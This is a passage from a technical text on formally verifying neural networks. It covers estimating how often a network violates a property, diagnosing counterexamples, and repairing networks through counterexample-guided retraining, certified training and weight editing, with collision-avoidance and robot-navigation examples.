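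The exact mode determined whether property φ3 holds for all 45 networks in a total of about 23 minutes. The approximate mode took 52 seconds but failed to prove the property for 13 of the 42 networks where it holds. The inputs for φ2 cover a much larger range, and when Yang and colleagues ran NNV's exact mode on that property, it finished for only 14 of the 45 networks within five hours each. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the tool, which adds a mode for networks too large for exact analysis. This mode samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

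Even an exact violation set describes only the model that the tool analysed. Tran and colleagues tested a network that controls a car's distance from the vehicle in front, in a scenario where that vehicle suddenly brakes. With a linear model of the two vehicles' motion, the controller was unsafe only if the vehicle in front started at less than 27 metres per second. When they added a small friction term to the model, NNV found violations in every range of starting speeds they tried.

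### Counting violations with an ordinary verifier

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* treats the inputs as points on a fine grid and counts those that violate the property. Its exact algorithm uses two queries to check whether a range of inputs contains any that violate the property and any that satisfy it. A range with no violations adds nothing to the count, and a range with only violations adds all its points. If a range contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the queries for each half. In the paper's two-input illustration, where each input runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the algorithm finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

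When the ranges are 1/64 wide, one range in the example network, from 0.734375 to 0.75, contains only violations. Two others contain both violations and non-violations, and the rest contain no violations. The violation rate is therefore between 1/64 and 3/64, or about 1.6% and 4.7%. With ranges 1/1,024 wide, the limits are 3.9% and 4.1%.

Without a grid, the halving would never finish, because no cut falls exactly on 0.72 or 0.76. But a coarse grid distorts the answer. With steps of 0.01, the only violations are 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75, which make up 3 of 101 points, or 3.0%. With steps of 0.001, 39 of 1,001 points are violations, or 3.9%.

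Counting violations is at least as hard as finding one, since a count above zero shows that one exists. The researchers prove that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. Their proof uses the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT puzzle. If each input must be 0 or 1, every solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the puzzle's solutions, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

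### Estimating the count from one small piece

Because exact counting takes so long, the paper also proposes an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some violating inputs, splits the range of one input variable at their median, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining range is small enough to count the violations exactly, then doubles that count once for each split.

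In the example network, the median violation is x = 0.74. A cut there leaves violations with a total length of 0.02 on each side, and doubling that length gives the correct rate of 4%. If the sampled median were 0.75 instead, the two sides would contain 0.03 and 0.01, so the estimate would be either 6% or 2%. The method chooses each side with equal probability, so the estimates would still average 4%. A cut away from the true median makes individual estimates less precise but doesn't change their average.

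CountingProVe turns these estimates into a lower bound by multiplying each one by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number. Their average is then slightly below the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, so each estimate is too high with probability less than 2^(−β). The method repeats the process t times and keeps the smallest estimate, which is too high only if all t are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, as in the experiments, this happens with probability below 2^(−7), or 0.8%. For an upper bound on the violation rate, the method computes a lower bound on the share of inputs that satisfy the property and subtracts it from 100%. Each bound is correct with probability at least 99.2%, so both are correct with probability at least 98.4%.

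For small networks with two inputs, the exact algorithm took between three and four hours, and CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes. With five or ten inputs, the exact algorithm didn't finish in 24 hours. The researchers also applied both methods to φ2 on 34 collision-avoidance networks. The exact algorithm timed out on every one, while CountingProVe took about four hours per network. For network 2.7, for example, it computed bounds of 2.35% and 5.22% on the violation rate.

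When the lower bound is zero, the interval doesn't show whether a violation exists. For network 3.3, the interval was still 0% to 2.54% after four hours of approximate counting. The researchers include this network among the 34 that violate φ2, but when they ran α,β-CROWN, an ordinary verifier, on it, the verifier returned UNSAT in 74 seconds, meaning that no violation exists.

### Bounds for a known distribution of inputs

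A branch-and-bound search can also give lower and upper limits on the rate whenever it stops, as in the example with ranges 1/64 wide. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does this for φ2 on three of the collision-avoidance networks. Within an hour, the two limits were less than 0.7% apart for each network, whereas a newer exact counting method needed at least four hours. Unlike CountingProVe's limits, these are certain to hold if the verifier is sound.

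If the engineer knows how the inputs vary in use, the same approach can bound the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* describes a method for inputs that follow a normal distribution, a common model of sensor noise. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to find those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then adds up the probabilities of the safe boxes and the unsafe boxes separately.

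Suppose the inputs to the example network are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the verifier has proved that every input from 0.73 to 0.75 fails, the probability of failure is at least 0.45%. If it has also proved that every input below 0.71 or above 0.77 is safe, the probability is at most 1.4%. Checking the inputs between these ranges would bring the bounds closer to the true value of 0.92%.

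To save time, the method runs the network on a sample of inputs, favors those with outputs close to the limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves become the boxes, so many of the cuts fall near the edge of the violation set. The method always divides the undecided box with the highest probability next. It was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. However, the result depends on the assumed distribution. If the mean in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the probability of failure would be about 15%.

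### Random tests

Random testing estimates the failure rate without a verifier. The engineer draws inputs independently from the distribution of interest, runs the model on each and counts the violations. If 10,000 random inputs to the example network produced 400 violations, the estimate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 4.4%. The precision depends on the number of tests and violations, not on the size of the input space or the network. Sampling therefore still works for very large models, and is often the only option for them. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes exact methods as computationally intractable for language models with millions or billions of parameters.

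Small samples easily miss violations. If the violation rate is r, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − r)^n. At a rate of 4%, eleven random tests all pass with probability 0.96^11, or about 0.64. It takes 74 random tests to find at least one violation with probability 0.95.

The same formula bounds the violation rate when all n tests pass. If the rate were above roughly 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would be free of violations, so an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. No number of passing tests brings it to zero, which is the rate an UNSAT answer guarantees.

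Sampling can also help to locate the violations. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, look for all the inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs. If the chosen outputs are those that break a postcondition, the result approximates the violation set. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, trains a collection of decision trees on the results and takes the boxes in which every sampled input produced the chosen output. It then tests most of these boxes with n new random inputs, where

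n = ln(δ) / ln(R).

If all n new samples from a box produce the chosen output, then at least a share R of the box does too, with confidence 1 − δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this takes 1,379 samples per box. New samples matter because the trees select boxes that look uniform, and a box with only a few training samples can look uniform by chance. On one control task, the boxes were wrong over 3.4% of their volume without the new samples and 0.3% with them.

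RF-ProVe skips the extra tests for a box that already contains n suitable training samples. This is less rigorous, because the trees used those samples to choose the box. The measured errors were still below the target of 0.5%.

Marzari and colleagues compared the methods on networks for vertical collision avoidance, searching for all the inputs that lead to a particular advisory:

| Method | Regions | Share of the set covered | Wrongly included | Average time |
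|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP, with proofs | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe, with sampling | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

Most of the time saved over the exact method comes from accepting about 90% of the set instead of all of it. RF-ProVe saves more time by testing its boxes instead of proving them, so a box may contain a small region of inputs that behave differently, like the corners that Dimitrov and colleagues found.

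### Why a solver's counterexamples don't give a rate

If a solver returns ten counterexamples for the example network, all ten violate the property, because a solver returns only inputs that do. It could also return ten for the network that outputs 0.75 for every x, where the violation rate is 100%, so the rate can't be estimated from the counterexamples alone. Estimating it requires sampling inputs in a way that favours neither passing nor failing ones.

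The positions of the counterexamples are also a poor guide to how much of the input space fails. If each new query excludes only the exact points already found, the solver may return 0.75, then 0.7499, then 0.7498. If it returns points that are far apart, the inputs between them may be safe. Starting a gradient search from random points doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because the search moves away from those points. In the example network, a search with steps of 0.01 reaches a violation from every starting point between 0 and 1, so its success rate is 100% although only 4% of the inputs are violations.

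An engineer can bound the violation set by querying the solver until it returns UNSAT, requiring each new counterexample to be at least some distance, say 0.01, from all the earlier ones. The solver might return 0.75, 0.73 and 0.74, and then UNSAT. Every violation must then lie within 0.01 of one of these three points, so the violation set lies between 0.72 and 0.76. Without the UNSAT result, the three counterexamples would not rule out violations elsewhere. When the model has many inputs, this approach can require an enormous number of queries.

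### Small rates in large spaces

Shares of volume become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows. If a model has 20 inputs and fails whenever all of them are in the upper half of their ranges, the violation rate is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A random search would need about three million tests to find a violation with probability 0.95. But the violations span half the range of every input, and they could be common if the inputs tend to be high together in use. The effect matters even for the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. A box that covers half of each input's range has 3.1% of the volume, which is within the interval that CountingProVe gave for network 2.7.

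Images are an extreme case. Each small colour photograph in the PARADE experiments consists of 3,072 numbers. On the largest network, the attack could change each number by up to two of the 256 brightness levels in either direction, which allows about 5^3072, or 10^2147, different images. The median box contains 10^573 adversarial images, about one part in 10^1574 of that search range. Random noise would almost never produce an image in that box, but the attack PARADE relies on found one.

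A low violation rate offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the input. For the example network, the attacker can submit x = 0.75. The size of the region matters more if the attacker can't control the input exactly or if the defender adds noise. Randomised smoothing, for example, is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, so correct answers on the surrounding images can outnumber the wrong answer on an isolated adversarial one. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked networks defended in this way with images from near the centres of their proved boxes. They measured an attack's strength by how far from the attacking image the smoothed classifier kept giving the same wrong answer. The individual attacks from which they had built the boxes were, on average, only 16% to 48% as strong.

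Rare violations can also matter without an attacker. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports on thousands of agents trained to cross a grid or steer a robot to a target. Some of the agents' adversarial inputs were concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss, but even a few of these inputs had a major effect on safety. In a closed loop, a controller may also reach a small region of the input space far more often than the region's volume suggests.

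## Using counterexamples to debug and retrain a model

Once an engineer has decided that a counterexample shows a fault in the model and not in the property, they need to find the cause and remove it. Every output of a neural network depends on many weights at once, so they cannot trace the failure to one faulty place, as a programmer can trace a failing input to a faulty line of code. Instead, they diagnose the fault mostly by running the model on other inputs and seeing which fail.

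### Which inputs matter

For the earlier two-tree model and the property y ≤ 4, the solver returned the counterexample (0.8, 0.1), where y = 5. The engineer can vary one input at a time to see which inputs cause the failure. Lowering x₁ to 0.6 while keeping x₂ at 0.1 reduces y to 3, and so does raising x₂ above 0.3 while keeping x₁ at 0.8. This failure therefore depends on both a high x₁ and a low x₂.

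The method can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a model outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, the output limit is 0.8, and the counterexample is (0.9, 0.9). Lowering either input alone leaves the output at 0.9, so neither seems to matter. The failure disappears only if the engineer lowers both.

A solver can also look for the smallest change that removes the failure. The engineer queries it for an input that meets the postcondition and lies within distance δ of the counterexample, then narrows δ by binary search. For the linear model y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 with an upper limit of 2.5, the counterexample (1, 0) gives y = 3. Lowering x₁ by 0.25 or raising x₂ by about 0.17 removes the failure, and if both can change, 0.1 each is enough. The inputs need comparable scales, since a change of 0.1 is large for a road's grip and negligible for a speed in km/h.

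The answer also depends on where the counterexample lies. In the two-tree model, (0.65, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.25) fail for the same reason, but the smallest change lowers x₁ for the first and raises x₂ for the second. Comparing several counterexamples makes the diagnosis less dependent on a single point. If x₂ is below 0.3 in all of them while x₁ varies widely, it is natural to suspect x₂. But solvers often return corners, or points close to the previous one, so a shared value may come from the search rather than the model. A model can also have several faults, and then its counterexamples may have nothing in common, as with the two-tree model's failures at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9).

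Looking up the training examples closest to the counterexample can also help. If none are nearby, the model probably needs more data in that region. If the nearby examples themselves break the property, the model has learned its data accurately, and retraining on the same data will push it toward violating the property.

### Searching data for groups that fail

Counterexamples are isolated points, and *SMLP* notes that they don't make clear which values of which variables explain the failure. The SMLP tool therefore includes subgroup discovery, a statistical method that searches a table of passing and failing inputs for groups that meet simple conditions and fail unusually often. It ranks the groups by a quality function, commonly the group's share of the data multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and the overall rate. Without the first factor, a group consisting of one failing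 input would get the highest possible score.

In the two-tree model, 47% of all inputs fail. If the data cover the square evenly, some of the groups score as follows:

| Group | Share of data | Failure rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3 | 35% | 100% | 0.186 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.115 |
| x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 12% | 100% | 0.064 |
| x₂ > 0.3 | 70% | 50% | 0.021 |

The top-ranked group is exactly one of the two failing boxes. The other box ranks below "x₁ ≤ 0.5", which mostly repeats the top-ranked group, so it helps to remove the top-ranked group's data and search again.

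Subgroup discovery needs passing inputs as well as counterexamples, because in a table of counterexamples alone, every group has a failure rate of 100%. Random samples may contain no failures if violations are rare, so sampling around known counterexamples is a reasonable compromise. A search through thousands of conditions will turn up some that look bad by chance, so the engineer should test any such group on fresh inputs. A verifier may also be able to prove that the whole group fails, as it can for a box around a counterexample.

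### The repair loop

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between verifying and retraining:

1. Run the verifier. If it returns UNSAT, stop.
2. If it returns a counterexample, add it to a list.
3. Retrain the model so that it meets the postcondition on every input in the list and still does its original task well.
4. Go back to step 1.

Unlike an ordinary training example, a counterexample provides only a limit on the output, not the correct output. At x = 0.75, the example network's output should be at most 0.72, but it is 0.03 higher. One way to correct this is to add a penalty to the usual training error, proportional to the excess. Once training removes the excess, the penalty is zero and no longer affects the weights. If the violation persists, training continues with a heavier penalty.

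Step 4 is essential, because retraining can satisfy the list in very different ways. One way to repair the example network at x = 0.75 is to subtract a narrow triangular bump that starts at 0.74, reaches a height of 0.05 at 0.75 and ends at 0.76. Three more ReLUs can produce it:

5·ReLU(x − 0.74) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.75) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.76).

The output at x = 0.75 falls to 0.70, so the old counterexample now satisfies the property. At x = 0.74 the bump is zero, so the output is still 0.74. Every x between 0.72 and 0.745 still violates the property, so the violation rate has only dropped from 4% to 2.5%.

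Another repair moves the bend from 0.75 to 0.71, which gives y = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.71). The output now peaks at 0.71, so the property holds for every input. Both repaired networks pass on the old counterexample, so passing is no evidence that a repair worked. Running the verifier again shows which network satisfies the property for every input.

### Repair as optimisation

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether this loop always ends. They write repair as an optimisation problem:

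minimise J(θ), subject to s(x, θ) ≥ 0 for every x that meets the precondition.

Here θ is the model's weights and biases, and J(θ) measures how badly the model does its ordinary task. The function s measures how far the output is inside the limit, so for the example network it is 0.72 − y. This problem belongs to the field of robust optimisation, where constraints must hold for every possible value of some quantity. The repair problem has one constraint for each permitted input, so it usually has infinitely many. The loop replaces them with a finite set, one for each counterexample found so far.

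If the loop ends and the last retraining step found the best model that satisfies the constraints on the list, that model is also the best possible repair. The verifier has proved that it has the property, and every other model with the property also satisfies the listed constraints, so none can do better. For a neural network, however, retraining may find only a local optimum, which no small change to the weights improves.

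Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the inputs and the counterexamples:

| Setting | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear models, with linear conditions on inputs and output | Yes |
| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, with a range for each input | Yes |
| Neural networks with bounded inputs | Open |
| Neural networks with unbounded inputs | No |
| A verifier that may return any counterexample | No, even for linear regression |

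Except in the last row, the verifier must return the worst counterexample each time. A linear model's worst input is always at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted region. The retrained model satisfies the property at every corner on the list, so the verifier can't return the same corner twice and eventually has none left to return. The same argument works for a single neuron, because its output never changes direction as one input rises and the others stay fixed.

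Boetius and colleagues use a very small model to show that repair may never finish if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. The model is y = θ − x, with x from 0 to 1, and the property is y ≥ 0. Retraining keeps θ as close to zero as the counterexamples found so far allow. The smallest θ that works for every x is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the verifier could return x = 1/6, and retraining would raise θ to 1/6. The verifier could then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, all valid counterexamples below 1/2. The loop would never end, because θ would approach 1/2 and never reach 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation would give x = 1 first, and one round of retraining would complete the repair.

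With unbounded inputs, even worst-case counterexamples may not help. In a simplified version of their proof, the network computes ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), and the two must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. Retraining keeps ReLU(−θ) at zero whenever it can, so θ is never negative. The verifier can then return x = θ, where the sum is 0, and retraining raises θ by at least 1. Each round moves θ further from −1, which would solve the problem.

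Bounding the inputs prevents this kind of escape, but Boetius and colleagues could not prove that the loop always ends even with bounded inputs. The worst input can lie anywhere in the permitted region, and it may move when the weights change. In the example network it lies at the bend, so every repair that shifts the bend also shifts the worst input.

### How the loop behaves in practice

Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier, ERAN, so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. They used the loop to try to repair 34 collision-avoidance networks that violate φ2, with a limit of three hours per network. The loop repaired all 34 when ERAN stopped at the first counterexample. When ERAN searched for the worst one, the loop repaired 28 and ran out of time on the rest. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but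 each search took longer. On 50 tasks that required an MNIST classifier to be robust at 25 images at once, the loop succeeded on 100% with the first counterexample and 96% with the worst.

The version without a termination guarantee did better. None of the failures looked like an endless loop. Either time ran out, or retraining could not remove the counterexamples already on the list. A verifier is unlikely to return counterexamples as unhelpful as those in the proof.

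The researchers also tried running a quick search first and calling the verifier only when the search found nothing more. On the MNIST tasks, this was the fastest method in 70% of cases when the search used projected gradient descent, and the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. Gradient search sometimes found larger violations than the verifier, which may have saved some rounds. On the collision-avoidance networks, it generally found no counterexamples. Another search tool, SpecAttack, was about ten times as fast as the verifier there, but it sped up the whole repair by less. It sometimes led to more rounds, and the final proofs sometimes took longer.

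### Repairing a linear model in one step

For linear regression, the argument about corners makes the loop unnecessary. An engineer can write down the constraint for every corner at the start and solve for the best coefficients directly. If training minimises the squared error, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly.

Take y = ax₁ + bx₂ + c, with both inputs from 0 to 1 and the property y ≤ 2.5. The four corners give four constraints:

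c ≤ 2.5, a + c ≤ 2.5, b + c ≤ 2.5 and a + b + c ≤ 2.5.

The original coefficients, 2, −3 and 1, break only a + c ≤ 2.5. If the training data cover the square evenly and fit the original model perfectly, the solution is approximately

y = 1.571x₁ − 2.571x₂ + 0.929.

The output at (1, 0) falls from 3 to exactly 2.5. A linear model can't change at one corner only, and here the output at the opposite corner, (0, 1), rises from −2 to about −1.64, although nothing was wrong there.

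Boetius and colleagues applied this method to models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000, which a database can use to look up entries. The property limits the error to ε positions. They compared it with two programs that use the repair loop, Ouroboros and SpecRepair, on 100 linear models:

| Method | Success, ε = 100 | Success, ε = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
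| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

These figures include models that already had the property. Quadratic programming is exact, so when it fails, no solution exists. It failed for 28% of the models at ε = 100, which means that no straight line satisfies the property with the safety margin of 0.01 that the researchers added against rounding errors. More retraining could not have helped in these cases, and the engineer would need a different kind of model or a looser limit.

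### Training a controller together with its certificate

Engineers also use counterexamples while designing a model, especially a controller. A stable controller brings a system back to a target state, for example a drone to a steady hover. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step the system takes. If this holds throughout a region that the system never leaves, the system settles at the target from any starting point in the region.

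V can be a neural network, trained together with the controller. The verifier searches for a state from which V does not decrease. If it finds one, training continues with that state added to the data. This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

A counterexample here refutes the certificate but not necessarily the controller, so sometimes only the certificate needs retraining. Suppose the controlled system moves from state (a, b) to (2b, 0). It reaches the target, (0, 0), within two steps from any state. From (0, 1), for example, it goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). With the certificate V = a² + b², the first of these steps raises V from 1 to 4, so (0, 1) is a counterexample. With V = a² + 5b², V falls from 5 to 4 and then to 0. It also falls from every other state except the target, because 4b² is less than a² + 5b² unless a and b are both zero.

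The 2025 competition included a benchmark of this kind, cersyve. Kaulen and colleagues describe its networks as neural certificates for control systems, with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers in the same competition, but the property has to hold over a whole region of states, which is usually much harder to verify than robustness around one image.

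Li and colleagues report that CEGIS typically needs specially designed starting weights and may produce a model that is hard to verify even if it is correct. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds as well as individual counterexamples. The method divides the permitted inputs into boxes, computes a bound on the worst violation in each box, and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. If a bound remains too loose, it splits the box. For the example network, training would have to push the upper bound on y below 0.72 in every box. A network with the narrow bump could not meet this condition, because the bound for any box containing 0.74 would be at least 0.74. For a controller that flies a simulated four-rotor drone in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that the verifier could check five times as fast as one trained with CEGIS.

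### Choosing among trained policies

If training takes little compute, an engineer can train many models and keep one for which the verifier finds no counterexample. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, did this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives readings from seven distance sensors and the direction and distance of the target, and selects one of three actions, which are to move forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers trained 780 policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, in which the network learns by trial and error from rewards. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

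They checked six properties. Three forbid driving into an obstacle ahead, or slightly to the left or right, when the robot could turn away. The other three forbid endless turning on the spot. Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six. The two policies that violated none were trained with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each training step can change the policy. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies the verifier had rejected did collide or get stuck.

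Gradient search would have been a poor basis for this choice. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of the 2,340 combinations of a policy and a collision property, while gradient search found them in only 1,421. Of the 919 combinations where gradient search found no violation, 705 contain one. The verifier's proofs also hold regardless of how many candidates the engineer has tried, whereas the best of 780 test results may be partly due to luck.

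The pattern of violations was also useful for diagnosis. Policies trained with the algorithm Reinforce violated the two properties against full circles 125 times, and 120 of those violations were circles to the right. Policies from the other two algorithms showed no such bias. A developer would reasonably look for something in the Reinforce training runs that favours right turns.

A policy can also avoid collisions by being too cautious, so Amir and colleagues measured how far away an obstacle has to be before each policy will safely move forward. One of the two remaining policies needed twice the distance of the other, so it may take longer routes or fail to reach a target close to an obstacle. Selecting a policy also took considerable computing time. Collision queries usually took seconds, but queries about full circles, which involve twelve consecutive decisions, usually took hours, and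 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit.

### What retraining can break

A repaired model satisfies the property that the verifier checked, but it may perform worse on its original task. Moving the example network's bend to 0.71 lowers the output by 0.16 for every x above 0.75, including inputs that never violated the property. At x = 0.9, the output falls from 0.3 to 0.14. If 0.3 was correct, the repair has introduced an error that no query about y ≤ 0.72 will detect.

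Measured losses from repair are often small. Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired collision-avoidance network with the original on more than 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples. The median repaired network gave the same advice as the original on about 99.5% of them. However, one network repaired with SpecAttack matched the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed no more on average than those of other repaired networks. That figure may be a misprint, or small changes may have reversed the order of nearly equal scores. The verifier accepted that network like all the others. The loop will also enforce a property that is too strict, as φ2 may have been for these networks.

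Retraining can also create violations elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid and measured the share of violating inputs in each cell at several points late in training. In one cell this share rose about tenfold over 60 training updates, and in another it fell by more than half, while the agents' ordinary performance hardly changed. They warn that a repair focused on one region may move the violations to another, perhaps indefinitely. Their agents were in ordinary training, with no list of old counterexamples to satisfy, so the warning applies more directly to retraining that concentrates on the latest counterexample than to retraining that also keeps the earlier ones. The cycle of finding counterexamples and retraining can still finish, as it did in the 34 successful repairs.

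Amir and colleagues saw models lose properties they had already learned. For each training algorithm, they had 52 families of five policies, and the policies within a family differed only in how long they had been trained. They found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO in which a policy never turned in full circles but a later one in the same family did. The verifier therefore has to check every property again after each round of retraining, including those that held before.

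### Editing the weights directly

Instead of retraining, an engineer can calculate new weights that provably remove the violation. This is easiest in the last layer. Write the example network as

y = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x − 0.75) + c,

where a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0 in the original. Changing these three numbers doesn't move the bend, so the network remains a straight line from 0 to 0.75 and another from 0.75 to 1. The highest output must be at one of the three ends. The property therefore holds for every x exactly when

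c ≤ 0.72, 0.75a + c ≤ 0.72 and a − 0.25b + c ≤ 0.72.

One solution is a = 0.98, b = 4 and c = −0.02, which gives an output of 0.715 at x = 0.75. No output changes by more than 0.04, compared with 0.16 when the bend moves to 0.71. Any solution to the constraints is guaranteed to have the required property, so this method doesn't need repeated rounds of counterexample search and retraining.

Changing weights in earlier layers moves the bends, so the engineer no longer knows in advance which points to check. If weights in several layers are unknown, the constraints also contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. A method by Sotoudeh and Thakur keeps the bends in place by using the original weights to decide which ReLUs are active and new weights to compute the values. Boetius and colleagues note that this method is guaranteed to end with the best repair but works only for two-dimensional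 inputs. Corsi and colleagues write that methods for patching weights mostly suit classifiers and are less suitable for agents that learn probabilities for their possible actions.

Goldberger and colleagues, who introduced a form of the repair loop in 2020, used a verifier to compute new weights that remove known counterexamples while staying as close as possible to the old ones. The fix is guaranteed only for those counterexamples, so the verifier still has to check the other inputs. A small change in the weights can also cause a larger change in the output. Moving the example network's bend by 0.04, for instance, changes its output by 0.16. Retraining needs more computing time and gives less control over the result, but it can use the original training data and isn't restricted to small inputs or a single layer.

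### Old counterexamples as regression tests

After every change, software developers rerun the inputs that exposed old bugs, a practice called regression testing. Old counterexamples can serve the same purpose. Replaying thousands of them takes seconds, and if one fails, the engineer knows without calling the solver that the new model violates the property. The engineer needs to store each input with the property it violated, since a later version of the precondition may exclude that input.

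If the retrained model passes on all the counterexamples, that is little evidence about other inputs, especially if retraining used the same counterexamples, because the model has then been trained to pass those tests. Keeping some counterexamples out of training helps. If the engineer retrains the example network on x = 0.75 and sets x = 0.74 aside, the network with the bump fails at 0.74 and the network with the bend at 0.71 passes.

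Old counterexamples also become less useful as the model changes. Corsi and colleagues trained several navigation models in the same way from different random starting weights. Four of these models collided in 17% to 21% of runs started near their own counterexamples, but in only 1% to 3% of runs started near a fifth model's counterexamples, about as rarely as in ordinary testing. Old counterexamples probably still lie close to the model's weak spots after light retraining, but they may be little better than random tests if the model is trained again from scratch.
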